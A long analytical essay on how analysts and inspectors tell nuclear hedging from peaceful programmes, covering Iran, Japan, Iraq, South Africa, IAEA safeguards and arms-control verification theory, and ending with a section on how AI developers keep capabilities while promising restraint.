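To judge the technical signs, an analyst asks how close the state is to weapons-usable material, whether its plants suit its reactors, and whether the programme involves hidden sites, covert purchases, the armed forces or weapons designers. Iran looked suspicious on all of these. Its large enrichment programme had no power reactor to supply, and was unlikely to have one for another ten to fifteen years. One Iranian firm took part in a scheme to buy 1,767 German valves for the Arak reactor through front companies in Turkey, using false paperwork, and 1,163 reportedly arrived. Iran had also obtained a document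 from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan on making uranium metal parts of the kind a bomb's core requires. Iran said it had never asked for the document.

Analysts study the national narrative, the account of the programme that leaders give at home. They look at how much importance leaders attach to nuclear technology, how leaders talk about weapons, and how far political rivals agree. Iranian leaders described foreign pressure as an attempt to deny the country technology, legal rights and status. Factions that disagreed on almost everything else supported enrichment, but Bowen and Moran found no similar agreement on building a bomb. They concluded that Iran was hedging as much "by default" as "by design", because its leaders had tied so much national pride to a civil programme that they could neither give it up nor openly turn it to weapons.

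Once other governments raise concerns, the analyst can also look at the state's diplomacy, including how it justifies its work, whether it keeps its agreements, and whether it tries to divide its critics. In October 2009 Iran agreed in principle to send much of its low-enriched uranium abroad in return for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, then refused the draft terms later that month. Bowen and Moran see this as part of a pattern of using talks to gain time. But they also report that President Ahmadinejad's rivals on every side had attacked the deal, so the reversal is weaker evidence of a plan to stall.

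A later chapter by Bowen, Esfandiary and Moran (2016), *The Nature of Nuclear Hedging*, presents the same three elements as general indicators for any suspected state. The technical questions are better indicators than the other two, because a government with an entirely peaceful programme would also talk about its rights and look for friends on the Security Council if others accused it of seeking a bomb. To know how much such behaviour reveals, one would have to compare suspected states with peaceful ones that faced similar accusations. *Iran's Nuclear Programme* examines in detail only the case that prompted the questions.

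Bowen and Moran also acknowledge that a hedge and a slow, deliberate route to the bomb can look the same for years. In 1985, the year North Korea joined the NPT, American officials noted that it was building a reactor that could produce plutonium for weapons. Suspicion grew over the next two decades, but some doubt remained until the nuclear test of 2006.

### Technical, insurance and hard hedgers

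Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, asked how states pursue nuclear weapons. Most scholars had neglected this question and focused on why states want the weapons. He developed his answer in a 2022 book, *Seeking the Bomb*, which uses a sequence of questions to separate three kinds of hedger. Shaw (2022) sets out that sequence in a review of the book, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*.

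The first question in the sequence is whether the state faces an acute security threat. If it does, the next is whether a great power has formally promised to protect it. If none has, the outcome depends on whether the country's political elite agrees on acquiring the bomb.

| Type of hedger | Acute threat | Formal protector | What could lead it to build a bomb | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No | Not decisive | A serious new threat | Argentina, Brazil |
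| Insurance | Yes | Yes | Losing the protector | Japan, West Germany |
| Hard | Yes | No | Agreement at home that it should | Sweden, Switzerland |

The examples come from MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* and a second review, Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*. A threatened state stops hedging and pursues the weapon when it has no protector and there is agreement at home. It may do so openly, in secret, or sheltered by a patron that has other reasons to tolerate it.

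Narang also lists five things to look for in a suspected hedger. *An Analysis of Nuclear Acquisition Theory Hedging Strategies*, a master's thesis by Thompson (2021), gives them as fissile material production, theoretical work on weapon design, delivery vehicles, declared interest in weapons, and the purpose the option would serve. A technical hedger has civil plants and no design work. An insurance hedger takes steps to shorten the time it would need to build a weapon if its protector left. A hard hedger may be very close to a weapon, but Narang concedes that outsiders will struggle to detect this at the time because much of the distinctive work is secret.

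Because of the secrecy, Thompson used public records of alliances and military disputes. These are easier to collect, but they measure a state's reasons for wanting a bomb rather than any steps it has taken towards one. Switzer finds a related problem in the theory. Its first test is whether a state faces a threat, but its starting assumption is that hostile neighbours drove the state to consider nuclear weapons. He also thinks a signed treaty matters less than whether the protected state trusts it.

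Shaw objects that Narang studied only states that had explored nuclear weapons, and this is the most damaging objection for anyone trying to tell hedging from peaceful activity. Narang's theory doesn't cover the majority of states, which never explored them, including some with large nuclear industries. An analyst can use the theory to identify what kind of hedger a state is, but only after deciding that it is hedging. It is doubtful that technical hedgers are hedging at all, since interest in the bomb may not extend beyond a political fringe. Bowen and Moran, who count a state as hedging only if it has a deliberate strategy, would call many of them merely latent.

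### The Nuclear Firewall

The IAEA checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the listed material is in the stated place and amount, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A state could pass both tests while building far more enrichment capacity than it could ever use.

The Carnegie Endowment's Nuclear Firewall project, to which Levite and Dalton both contributed, aims to distinguish peaceful programmes from weapons programmes more clearly. It adds tests of compatibility, cohesion and consistency. Compatibility means that an activity fits the peaceful purpose the state gives for it. For example, uranium enriched for medical isotopes should go to a plant that makes isotopes. Cohesion means that the mines, enrichment plants, fuel factories and reactors make sense together in size and timing. Consistency means that the state keeps to its own plans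 and statements over the years.

An analyst can apply these tests to every nuclear programme, including an ally's, without first suspecting anyone, which is an advantage over the other two frameworks. The tests also give an innocent government something definite to demonstrate. Their main weakness is that civil programmes often lack cohesion for ordinary reasons. Reactors run late, governments change their energy policy, and plants attract far fewer customers than they were designed for. A failed test therefore shows that the official explanation is incomplete, but the missing explanation may be incompetence. A passed test is also limited evidence, because a state can run a sensible declared programme alongside a secret one.

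### What each sign is worth

The value of a sign depends on how much more often hedging states show it than peaceful states do. The weights below are rough judgements on that basis for a state in peacetime.

| Sign | Civil or other innocent explanation | Evidential weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment above 20 percent | Naval reactors, some research reactors, medical isotopes | Strong if no working reactor or isotope plant uses the material |
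| Conversion of uranium or plutonium to metal | Some research and fast-reactor fuels, materials research | Moderate, and strong if no reactor uses metal fuel |
| Enrichment plant too large for the country's fuel needs | Planned reactors, exports, fear of losing foreign supply | Moderate, and weak if the reactors are under construction |
| Separated plutonium piling up | Delayed reactors, old reprocessing contracts | Weak to moderate |
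| Military control of nuclear sites | Protection from attack, naval propulsion | Moderate, and strong if the unit also works on explosives or warheads |
| Undeclared nuclear sites | Fear of bombing or sabotage, poor record-keeping | Strong |
| Covert purchases of equipment | Sanctions that also block civil goods | Weak to moderate in a country under sanctions |
| Experiments relevant to a nuclear explosive | Conventional weapons, mining, basic research | Strong, if the reports are reliable |
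| Public debate about having the bomb | A free press, electoral politics | Weak |
| No public debate at all | General censorship | Weak |

Iran's record shows how much the sign in the first row depends on what happens to the material afterwards. Iran first enriched uranium to 20 percent in 2010, saying it needed fuel for the Tehran research reactor. By February 2013 it had turned 111 kg of this uranium into fuel and sent it to the reactor, so the civil explanation was at least partly true. The uranium it later enriched to 60 percent had no comparable use. Enrichment above 20 percent is therefore a good warning sign, and the analyst's next step is to check whether the material has a civil user.

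Military control of a nuclear programme is an ambiguous sign, because any government would put soldiers around a plant that a neighbour had threatened to bomb, and many defence ministries own ordinary engineering firms. In Iran, the IAEA gathered evidence that defence companies had made centrifuge parts. It also found that organisations linked to the military had bought equipment for suspected weapons work. The second finding is much more informative, because guarding a plant does not require warhead research.

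Public debate, or the lack of it, is hard to interpret. Open talk about a bomb may mean that politicians want one, or only that they are free to discuss it. Silence may mean that nobody is interested or that the government forbids the subject. For many years Iran's security council effectively stopped the press from questioning the country's position in the nuclear talks, but it also censored many other subjects.

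### Japan and Iran under the three frameworks

Bowen and Moran place Japan at the advanced end of the hedging scale and Iran in 2014 at the limited end, based on capacity alone. They are more careful about Japan's intent. They cite Llewelyn Hughes, who argues that Japan practises a milder "institutional hedging", in which officials have no strategy for acquiring the bomb but have made sure that the formal barriers to it are "surmountable". Japan has reconsidered its position when its region became more dangerous. In a secret 1995 assessment, during a crisis over North Korea, its Defense Agency advised continued reliance on the United States, the same advice given in the study of the late 1960s.

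Narang has fewer doubts and classes Japan as an insurance hedger, largely because its leaders have told Washington what would happen if American protection failed. The Firewall tests lead to a third, mixed assessment. Japan does badly on cohesion because it has tonnes of separated plutonium and few reactors able to burn it. It does fairly well on compatibility, because MOX fuel is a real use for the plutonium, and its accounts are open to inspection.

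The frameworks give more consistent results for Iran before the 2025 war. Iran failed the tests of compatibility and cohesion, and its hidden sites and weapons research met most of Bowen and Moran's technical criteria. Narang also counts Iran as a hedger. It fits his description of a hard hedger because it had dangerous enemies, no formal protector and, on Bowen and Moran's evidence, no agreement at home about a bomb.

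The frameworks differ most clearly on secrecy. Bowen and Moran treat opacity as a central feature of hedging. An insurance hedger, however, wants its protector to notice the option, because the threat can't help keep the alliance together unless the protector knows about it. On Narang's account, Japanese ministers who mention the bomb in public are behaving as hedgers do, while concealment suggests a hard hedger or a state already pursuing the weapon. The Firewall tests mainly assess whether the programme makes sense, and a minister's remarks would count for much less.

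The Firewall tests are best for finding programmes that need explaining, and Bowen and Moran's technical questions are best for investigating them. Narang suggests what might lead a hedging state to build a weapon, which for Japan would be American withdrawal. None of these frameworks works well for Iran at present, because the bombing gave it strong reasons for secrecy whether or not it wants a weapon.

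### Adding up the signs

Suppose that 10 percent of the states capable of hedging do so, and that a sign such as an oversized enrichment plant appears in 80 percent of hedgers and 30 percent of the others. An analyst who sees this sign in a capable state should raise the estimated probability that it is hedging from 10 percent to about 23 percent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

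Out of 100 capable states, 10 hedge and 8 of those show the sign. Among the 90 that do not hedge, 27 show it too. An analyst who sees the sign is therefore looking at one of 35 states, of which 8 are hedgers:

8 ÷ (8 + 27) ≈ 23 percent

The sign more than doubles the probability that the state is hedging, but the state is still probably peaceful. If the signs are independent, each further sign multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.67. Independence here means that among hedgers, and separately among peaceful states, having one sign makes a state no more or less likely to have another.

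| Independent signs observed | Probability that the state is hedging |
|---|---|
| None yet looked for | 10 percent |
| One | 23 percent |
| Two | 44 percent |
| Three | 68 percent |

The absence of a sign is also evidence. If an analyst finds two signs and never looks for the third, the probability of hedging is 44 percent. If the analyst looks and establishes that the third is absent, the probability falls to about 18 percent. Someone who collects only incriminating evidence will therefore be far too confident.

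The starting figure matters just as much. If 30 percent of capable states hedged, one sign would raise the probability to 53 percent and three signs to 89 percent. The real share is uncertain because it depends on what counts as capable. Ten of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset went on to build weapons, which suggests that 10 percent may be too low for countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants. That figure is probably too high if every country with a research reactor and a few physicists counts as capable.

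Real signs are rarely independent, and this weakens the calculation more than any doubt about the percentages. A state under sanctions and threat of attack may buy equipment through front companies, put soldiers around its plants and keep some sites secret, all because it has powerful enemies. Suppose that a quarter of peaceful states are in this position and show each sign 90 percent of the time, while the rest show each sign 10 percent of the time. The average for peaceful states is still 30 percent, as before, but the share that show all three signs rises from under 3 percent to about 18 percent because the signs cluster in the same countries. If the signs remain independent among hedgers, a state with all three has only a 24 percent chance of being a hedger, down from 68 percent.

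Hedgers have enemies too, so their signs would also cluster. Even if every hedger that showed one sign showed all three, the probability of hedging would be only about 33 percent. A second sign is therefore most useful when it has a different cause from the first. Fear of bombing can explain why a state buries a plant, but not why it does research on warheads. Analysts also have to check whether several reports come from the same informant or intercepted shipment, because they may be counting one sign several times.

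### Programmes missed and programmes imagined

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order, but the declaration was incomplete. Iraq was secretly enriching uranium by several methods, including one that the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War and that foreign analysts had not expected anyone to revive. The American-led coalition began its air campaign with two nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors later identified more than twenty.

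Muammar Gaddafi's government admitted in December 2003 that Libya had a secret enrichment programme supplied by the Khan network, which had also sold it weapon design documents. The IAEA had not detected the programme, but American and British intelligence had penetrated the network and knew a good deal about the deliveries. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that the American agencies had correctly judged what Libya had bought but had been less accurate about what it could do with the equipment, much of which was still in crates.

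Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help, inside a building that disguised its shape. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images for years without knowing what it was. Israel obtained photographs from inside and destroyed the reactor in September 2007. In April 2008, US intelligence officials said they had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no reprocessing plant and no warhead work. Syria denied that it was a reactor, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely was. The reactor had no power lines and no plausible civil use, so it would have failed the Firewall tests immediately if anyone had known about it.

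American intelligence made the opposite error over Iraq. An estimate in October 2002 said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Much of the case depended on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, citing their quality, their price and the secrecy of the purchase. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted the programme at all. The tubes were for rockets, and investigators found after the 2003 invasion that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

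The agencies' several arguments about the tubes all rested on one purchase. Iraq also had a non-nuclear reason for secrecy, because UN sanctions barred it from buying such tubes for any purpose. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and reported the following March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the American and British governments gave this little weight. Many officials remembered how much they had missed in 1991, so they already thought Iraq was probably guilty and treated the absence of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

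These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because correct judgements attract less attention. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in the foreword to Levite and Dalton's essay that the American record on proliferation has mostly been "reassuringly good". But that record may undercount false alarms, especially if analysts overlook innocent motives as often as Levite argued in *Nuclear Latency and Hedging* (2019). A missed programme is eventually revealed by a test, a defector or a ruined building, while a false suspicion may never be disproved because it is hard for a government to prove that it had no plan for a bomb.

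### Gaming the signs

Once analysts publish a list of warning signs, a government can arrange its programme to avoid them. In a 1972 passage that Bowen and Moran quote, the political scientist George Quester described how a state could accumulate plutonium first and leave bomb design until later, which would allow "honest disclaimers" of any work on bombs. More recently, Iran kept enriching uranium to 20 percent but held its stockpile below Israel's limit of 240 kg, partly by turning some of it into reactor fuel.

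A state might also exaggerate its progress toward a weapon to worry an enemy or impress an ally. Levite's original definition of hedging covers a government that only appears to maintain a weapons option. Saddam Hussein was reluctant to dispel every doubt about his weapons, partly because he feared Iran.

The best reply to the objection is that avoiding some signs of hedging requires real restraint. Uranium that Iran had made into reactor fuel would have taken longer to use in a bomb, whatever Iran's motive for converting it. A government that limits its enrichment plant to the needs of its reactors gives up capacity, and one that postpones warhead research will need more time if it later decides to build a bomb. Analysts should therefore give most weight to signs that are hard to fake or avoid, such as the size of an enrichment plant and how its uranium is used, and least to speeches, religious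 rulings and a cooperative tone in negotiations.

This reply does not cover work that a state can hide easily. A few physicists with computers can study warhead design without a large building or an unusual purchase, and a published list of indicators would tell them what to conceal. Intelligence agencies can keep some indicators secret to catch such work. But other governments are then asked to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence, and since 2003 many have been unwilling to do that.

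## What inspectors can and cannot establish

Governments that distrust another country's secret intelligence may still accept the findings of international inspectors, who work under rules the inspected state has agreed to. The IAEA has the most developed inspection system. Its inspectors are good at checking whether a state still has the nuclear material it declared. They find it much harder to establish that the state has no undeclared material, and they rarely get to look for work on the bomb itself.

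### From declaration to conclusion

A state under IAEA safeguards begins by declaring all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. It then keeps accounts for each plant and reports changes to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh items, and take samples for analysis. From time to time the operator measures everything in the plant, and the inspectors work out how much is missing from the accounts:

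opening stock + material received or produced − material sent out − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material in a plant's records rarely matches the measured amount, because nobody can measure exactly what is in the pipes, powders and waste. In a small plant the error hardly matters. But in a large reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent measurement error is 80 kg, or ten "significant quantities" of 8 kg each, so the accounts alone could not reveal the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and they check large plants more often.

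Seals and cameras give inspectors what they call continuity of knowledge. If nobody has broken a seal, the last count of the material behind it is still valid. If inspectors lose that continuity, they have to measure everything again and may never learn what happened in between. The IAEA warned in February 2026 that it had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*.

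The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran's breakout time was shorter than a month, so monthly visits could have come too late. In practice, inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants much more often.

Since the 1990s inspectors have also used environmental sampling. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse single, invisible particles. Enrichment plants shed such particles, and cleaning rarely removes them all, so a wipe can show that a plant enriched uranium further than its operator admitted, but not how much uranium it enriched to that level. Particles also travel on equipment, and some of the highly enriched uranium that inspectors detected in Iran in 2003 had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

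The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme from inspectors. A state that adopts it also reports on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can go elsewhere to resolve a question. The state is still allowed to cover up commercial or military secrets during these visits. The IAEA considers the protocol significantly helpful for verifying that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

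To reach that finding, known as the broader conclusion, the IAEA must see no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities, according to a table by JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency. The IAEA's annual statement for 2025 divides most states with comprehensive agreements as follows.

| States | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With the Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
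| With the Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Without the Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| With an old exemption for states that have little or no nuclear material | 11 | None |

The states in the last row are mostly of little concern, but the old exemption limits inspection so much that the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them.

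### Correct and complete

Inspectors can show that a declaration is correct by visiting the places it lists, but to show that it is complete, they would have to rule out everywhere else. They can only report that they found no sign of undeclared activity, and the value of that report depends on how widely they could look. This is why the IAEA often takes years to reach the broader conclusion that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, even when the state cooperates.

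North Korea shows how far inspectors can get without full access. In 1992 it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. This showed the declaration was incomplete, but the inspectors could not say whether the undeclared plutonium was a matter of grams or kilograms. To find out, they asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold reprocessing waste. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

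In June 2025, inspectors could still count Iran's declared uranium, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could not give an assurance that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the outstanding questions.

A state can receive even the broader conclusion and still keep the ability to build a weapon, as Japan does. Levite and Dalton point out that a threshold state could comply with IAEA safeguards throughout, and could even use its dealings with the agency to argue that it had reached the threshold legitimately. A government that wants others to believe in its capability benefits when inspectors publish the size of its uranium stock every three months.

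### Weapons work and naval fuel

IAEA safeguards agreements cover nuclear material, but much of the work on a warhead, such as developing explosives, electronics and computer models, uses none. The agency can ask about such work if it seems connected to nuclear material, but it has no general right to search military laboratories.

Weaponisation would be hard to inspect even with a wider mandate. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare it with the production of fissile material, which is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weaponisation is smaller in scale, and a state could do it quickly at any of many military bases and disguise it as tests of conventional explosives. The IAEA waited more than three years for access to a building at Iran's Parchin military base where it suspected weaponisation work. By the time Iran allowed sampling in 2015, it had rebuilt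 much of the site. Iranian staff took the samples while inspectors monitored them, and the results were largely inconclusive.

Another gap is that a state may withdraw submarine fuel from IAEA safeguards. The state must first agree on the terms with the agency, including how long the exemption will last, and must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

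A submarine reactor can run for decades on one load of fuel, and navies do not let outsiders study its design. Inspectors might be able to seal the fuel before it enters the submarine and check it when it comes out, but they would have little direct evidence about it in between. For half a century no state used the exemption. Brazil and Australia have opened talks with the IAEA about it, and the terms will matter more for Brazil because it makes its own fuel.

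### South Africa

South Africa is the best example of inspectors reconstructing a past weapons programme. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that October. It did not mention that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining, and the treaty did not require it to. The agency's members asked inspectors to check whether the list was complete, so the inspectors began by investigating how much highly enriched uranium South Africa could have made.

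IAEA inspectors could not estimate the output of South Africa's enrichment plant from its design capacity, because the plant had often broken down and had once stood idle for well over a year. They went through its old operating records and compared the uranium fed in with the product and depleted uranium that came out. At first the figures did not quite match. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team, which visited the former weapons plants, questioned staff, and traced the uranium from the dismantled bombs back into the civil stock. Inspectors also watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari unusable.

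By September 1993 the IAEA had found no sign that the list was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme had survived. It judged the declared amount of highly enriched uranium consistent with what the plant could have produced.

The evidence could show only that South Africa's declaration was "consistent with" what inspectors found. The largest uncertainty came from the depleted uranium, because a slight error in measuring a very large quantity can hide a bomb's worth of material. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has left 500 tonnes of depleted uranium, and inspectors overestimate its uranium-235 content by one hundredth of a percentage point. The error would equal 50 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. The same problem affects any old enrichment plant. South Africa had also destroyed its weapon designs and taken the bombs apart before inspectors arrived, so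 they had to rely on records of the dismantling. The IAEA did not reach the broader conclusion about South Africa until 2010.

This took much more cooperation than the law required. South Africa invited inspectors to go anywhere at any time, within reason, and it had kept the plant's operating records. It also had little reason to fear inspection. The government had decided to give up the bomb, wanted to end the country's isolation, and faced no enemy looking for targets. Few of the states that worry other governments are in that position.

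### Chemical and biological weapons

OPCW inspectors watch members destroy their declared chemical weapons and make routine visits to declared industrial plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, although the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection within twelve hours if three-quarters of its members agree. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets and can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country.

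No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Britain did not request one in Russia after the Salisbury poisoning, and staff at a small laboratory could have moved or destroyed everything of interest in the 108 hours before inspectors had to be let in. A government that demands an inspection also needs to know which building to search. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government will say they have cleared it and may demand an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. OPCW staff made all their progress in Syria without a challenge inspection.

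The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It has a small support office in Geneva, and members are supposed to exchange annual declarations, which nobody verifies. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Russia took accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine to the Council in 2022, and the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

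| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting body | IAEA | OPCW | None |
| Routine checks | Declared nuclear material | Destruction of declared weapons, and declared industrial plants | None |
| Means of checking undeclared sites | Additional Protocol visits and special inspections | Challenge inspections, never used | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council |
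| Largest gap | Hidden plants and weaponisation | Undeclared stocks and small-scale production | Nearly everything a member does not choose to reveal |

Plutonium is easier to account for than bacteria, partly for physical reasons. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be eight kilograms next year, so inspectors can keep track of it. A laboratory can grow a vial of bacteria into a large stock within weeks and destroy that stock overnight. Inspectors could still compare the laboratory's equipment, staff and output with its stated purpose, as they did with the growth medium in Iraq, but they could not account for all of its bacteria.

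Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in December 2022 to look for ways to strengthen the treaty and verify compliance. They hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but the talks in Geneva had not produced an agreement on verification by the start of 2026. The group's final deadline is the next review conference, due no later than 2027, and every decision needs consensus. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI-based verification system for the convention. He did not say what data it would use or who would have to supply it.

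### When inspection could help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for why states so rarely accept the inspections that would reassure their rivals. Their argument has five premises:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals would both gain from a deal that reached the result of an arms race without the cost.
2. Such a deal lasts only if each side is likely enough to catch the other cheating.
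3. Satellites and spies are sometimes good enough for this. If they are not, the state under suspicion has to let outsiders in.
4. What the outsiders see may also help an enemy attack, for instance by showing where the air defences are or how few shells are in store.
5. The enemy cannot convincingly promise not to use that information.

No deal is possible when one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

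Their model gives a condition for the least inspection needed. Leaving out a discount for the future, a state will comply with a deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work produces the weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the state can lose if it cheats. G is what the state would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work.

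With illustrative values of 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, inspectors need to catch about 22 percent of unfinished attempts if secret work has a 10 percent chance of success, and about 63 percent if it has a 20 percent chance. A state with more latency therefore has to accept more intrusive inspection to be equally reassuring. If a state thinks it can safely allow only enough inspection to catch 50 percent of unfinished attempts, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second.

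The history that Coe and Vaynman examine mostly fits. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stockpiles were, and France might then have stopped trusting its promise of help against Germany. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty banning the two countries' intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. A sensor at one missile factory could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

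In Iraq, the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. Coe and Vaynman think that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is doubtful, because Iraq admitted inspectors in November 2002, even to presidential palaces, and the United States still invaded.

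On 2 February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that the attacks on its territory and the continuing threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable", PBS reports. The agency had offered in 2025 to discuss new inspection arrangements that took account of Iran's security concerns (IAEA, 2025). Iran's fear that inspections could reveal targets is more credible for military bases than for the uranium at Isfahan, whose general location its enemies already know.

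A trusted third party could keep a state's secrets from its rivals by examining everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. The IAEA is supposed to work this way. But the inspected state has to believe that no rival government will obtain what the inspectors learn, and the American use of inspections in Iraq made that harder to believe.

The clearest counterexample to the theory is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. In Coe and Vaynman's model, which has only two states, a deal should always be possible where there is no trade-off. The trade-off hardly arose with this treaty because both countries could check compliance by satellite, yet the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against other countries' missiles.

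Others think the main obstacle comes before verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal, and finds little sign that they are. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, saying that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants arms control to stabilise. Coe and Vaynman could answer that even bitter enemies would save money by agreeing on whatever result an arms race would produce. That argument holds only if the enemies expect roughly the same result, and states often enter arms races because they expect different ones.

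### Telling military from civil uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) start from the same trade-off and ask why it is worse for some technologies than others. Almost every technology has both civil and military uses, so they look for differences of degree.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspection depends first on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civil one. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, how its users deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. The second factor is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine something used everywhere will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement. Agreements should therefore be hardest to reach when a technology is widely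 used and its military and civil uses are hard to tell apart, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

They sorted 24 weapons technologies on this basis, and moved some from one group to another as the technology changed.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspection |
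| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of fissile material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology is the most important case for latency. An enrichment plant for reactor fuel looks like one for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But the plant is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspection would show the Soviet Union they were not building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack.

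Limits on weapons in space became harder to verify between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In 1967 the superpowers could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections because they could tell one another's satellites apart. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and armies and businesses both depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections would disclose too much.

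The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious counterexample, since biotechnology is in the dead zone and nearly every state has banned its use for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the convention supports their theory because it has serious verification problems. Their description is fair, but their reply makes the theory harder to disprove. If a missing agreement and an agreement without inspectors both count as confirmation, only a well-verified treaty could count against the theory.

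Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept regular inspections of private plants, even though the civil industry is enormous and it is hard to tell whether a chemical is meant for civil or military use. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, and note that companies successfully pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. If they are right, wide military use is a greater obstacle to inspection than wide civil use, which makes inspection more awkward but does not prevent it.

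They expect AI to fall into the dead zone. An outsider would need access to a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, and both armed forces and companies will use the technology for many other things they want to keep secret. They suggest giving up on limiting what states possess and instead regulating what states do with such technologies, because others can observe the effects. But a violation would come to light only after it had done its damage.

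## What AI developers keep when they promise restraint

Vaynman and Volpe suggested regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. AI developers' own promises already mostly work this way. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, paused training runs, withheld finished models and restricted what customers could do with released ones, but they usually kept the models.

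### Five forms of restraint

A developer can choose not to train a model, train it but not release it, release it with safeguards, limit its full abilities to selected users, or try to remove a dangerous capability from it. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large company that already has the chips it needs.

| Restraint | What the developer keeps | What reversal takes | Rough time |
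|---|---|---|---|
| Not training the model | Chips, data, methods, staff, earlier models | Starting or resuming the run | Weeks to months |
| Not releasing it | The finished weights, often in daily use inside the company | A decision, then safety tests and the systems a public product needs | None for internal use, weeks for a release |
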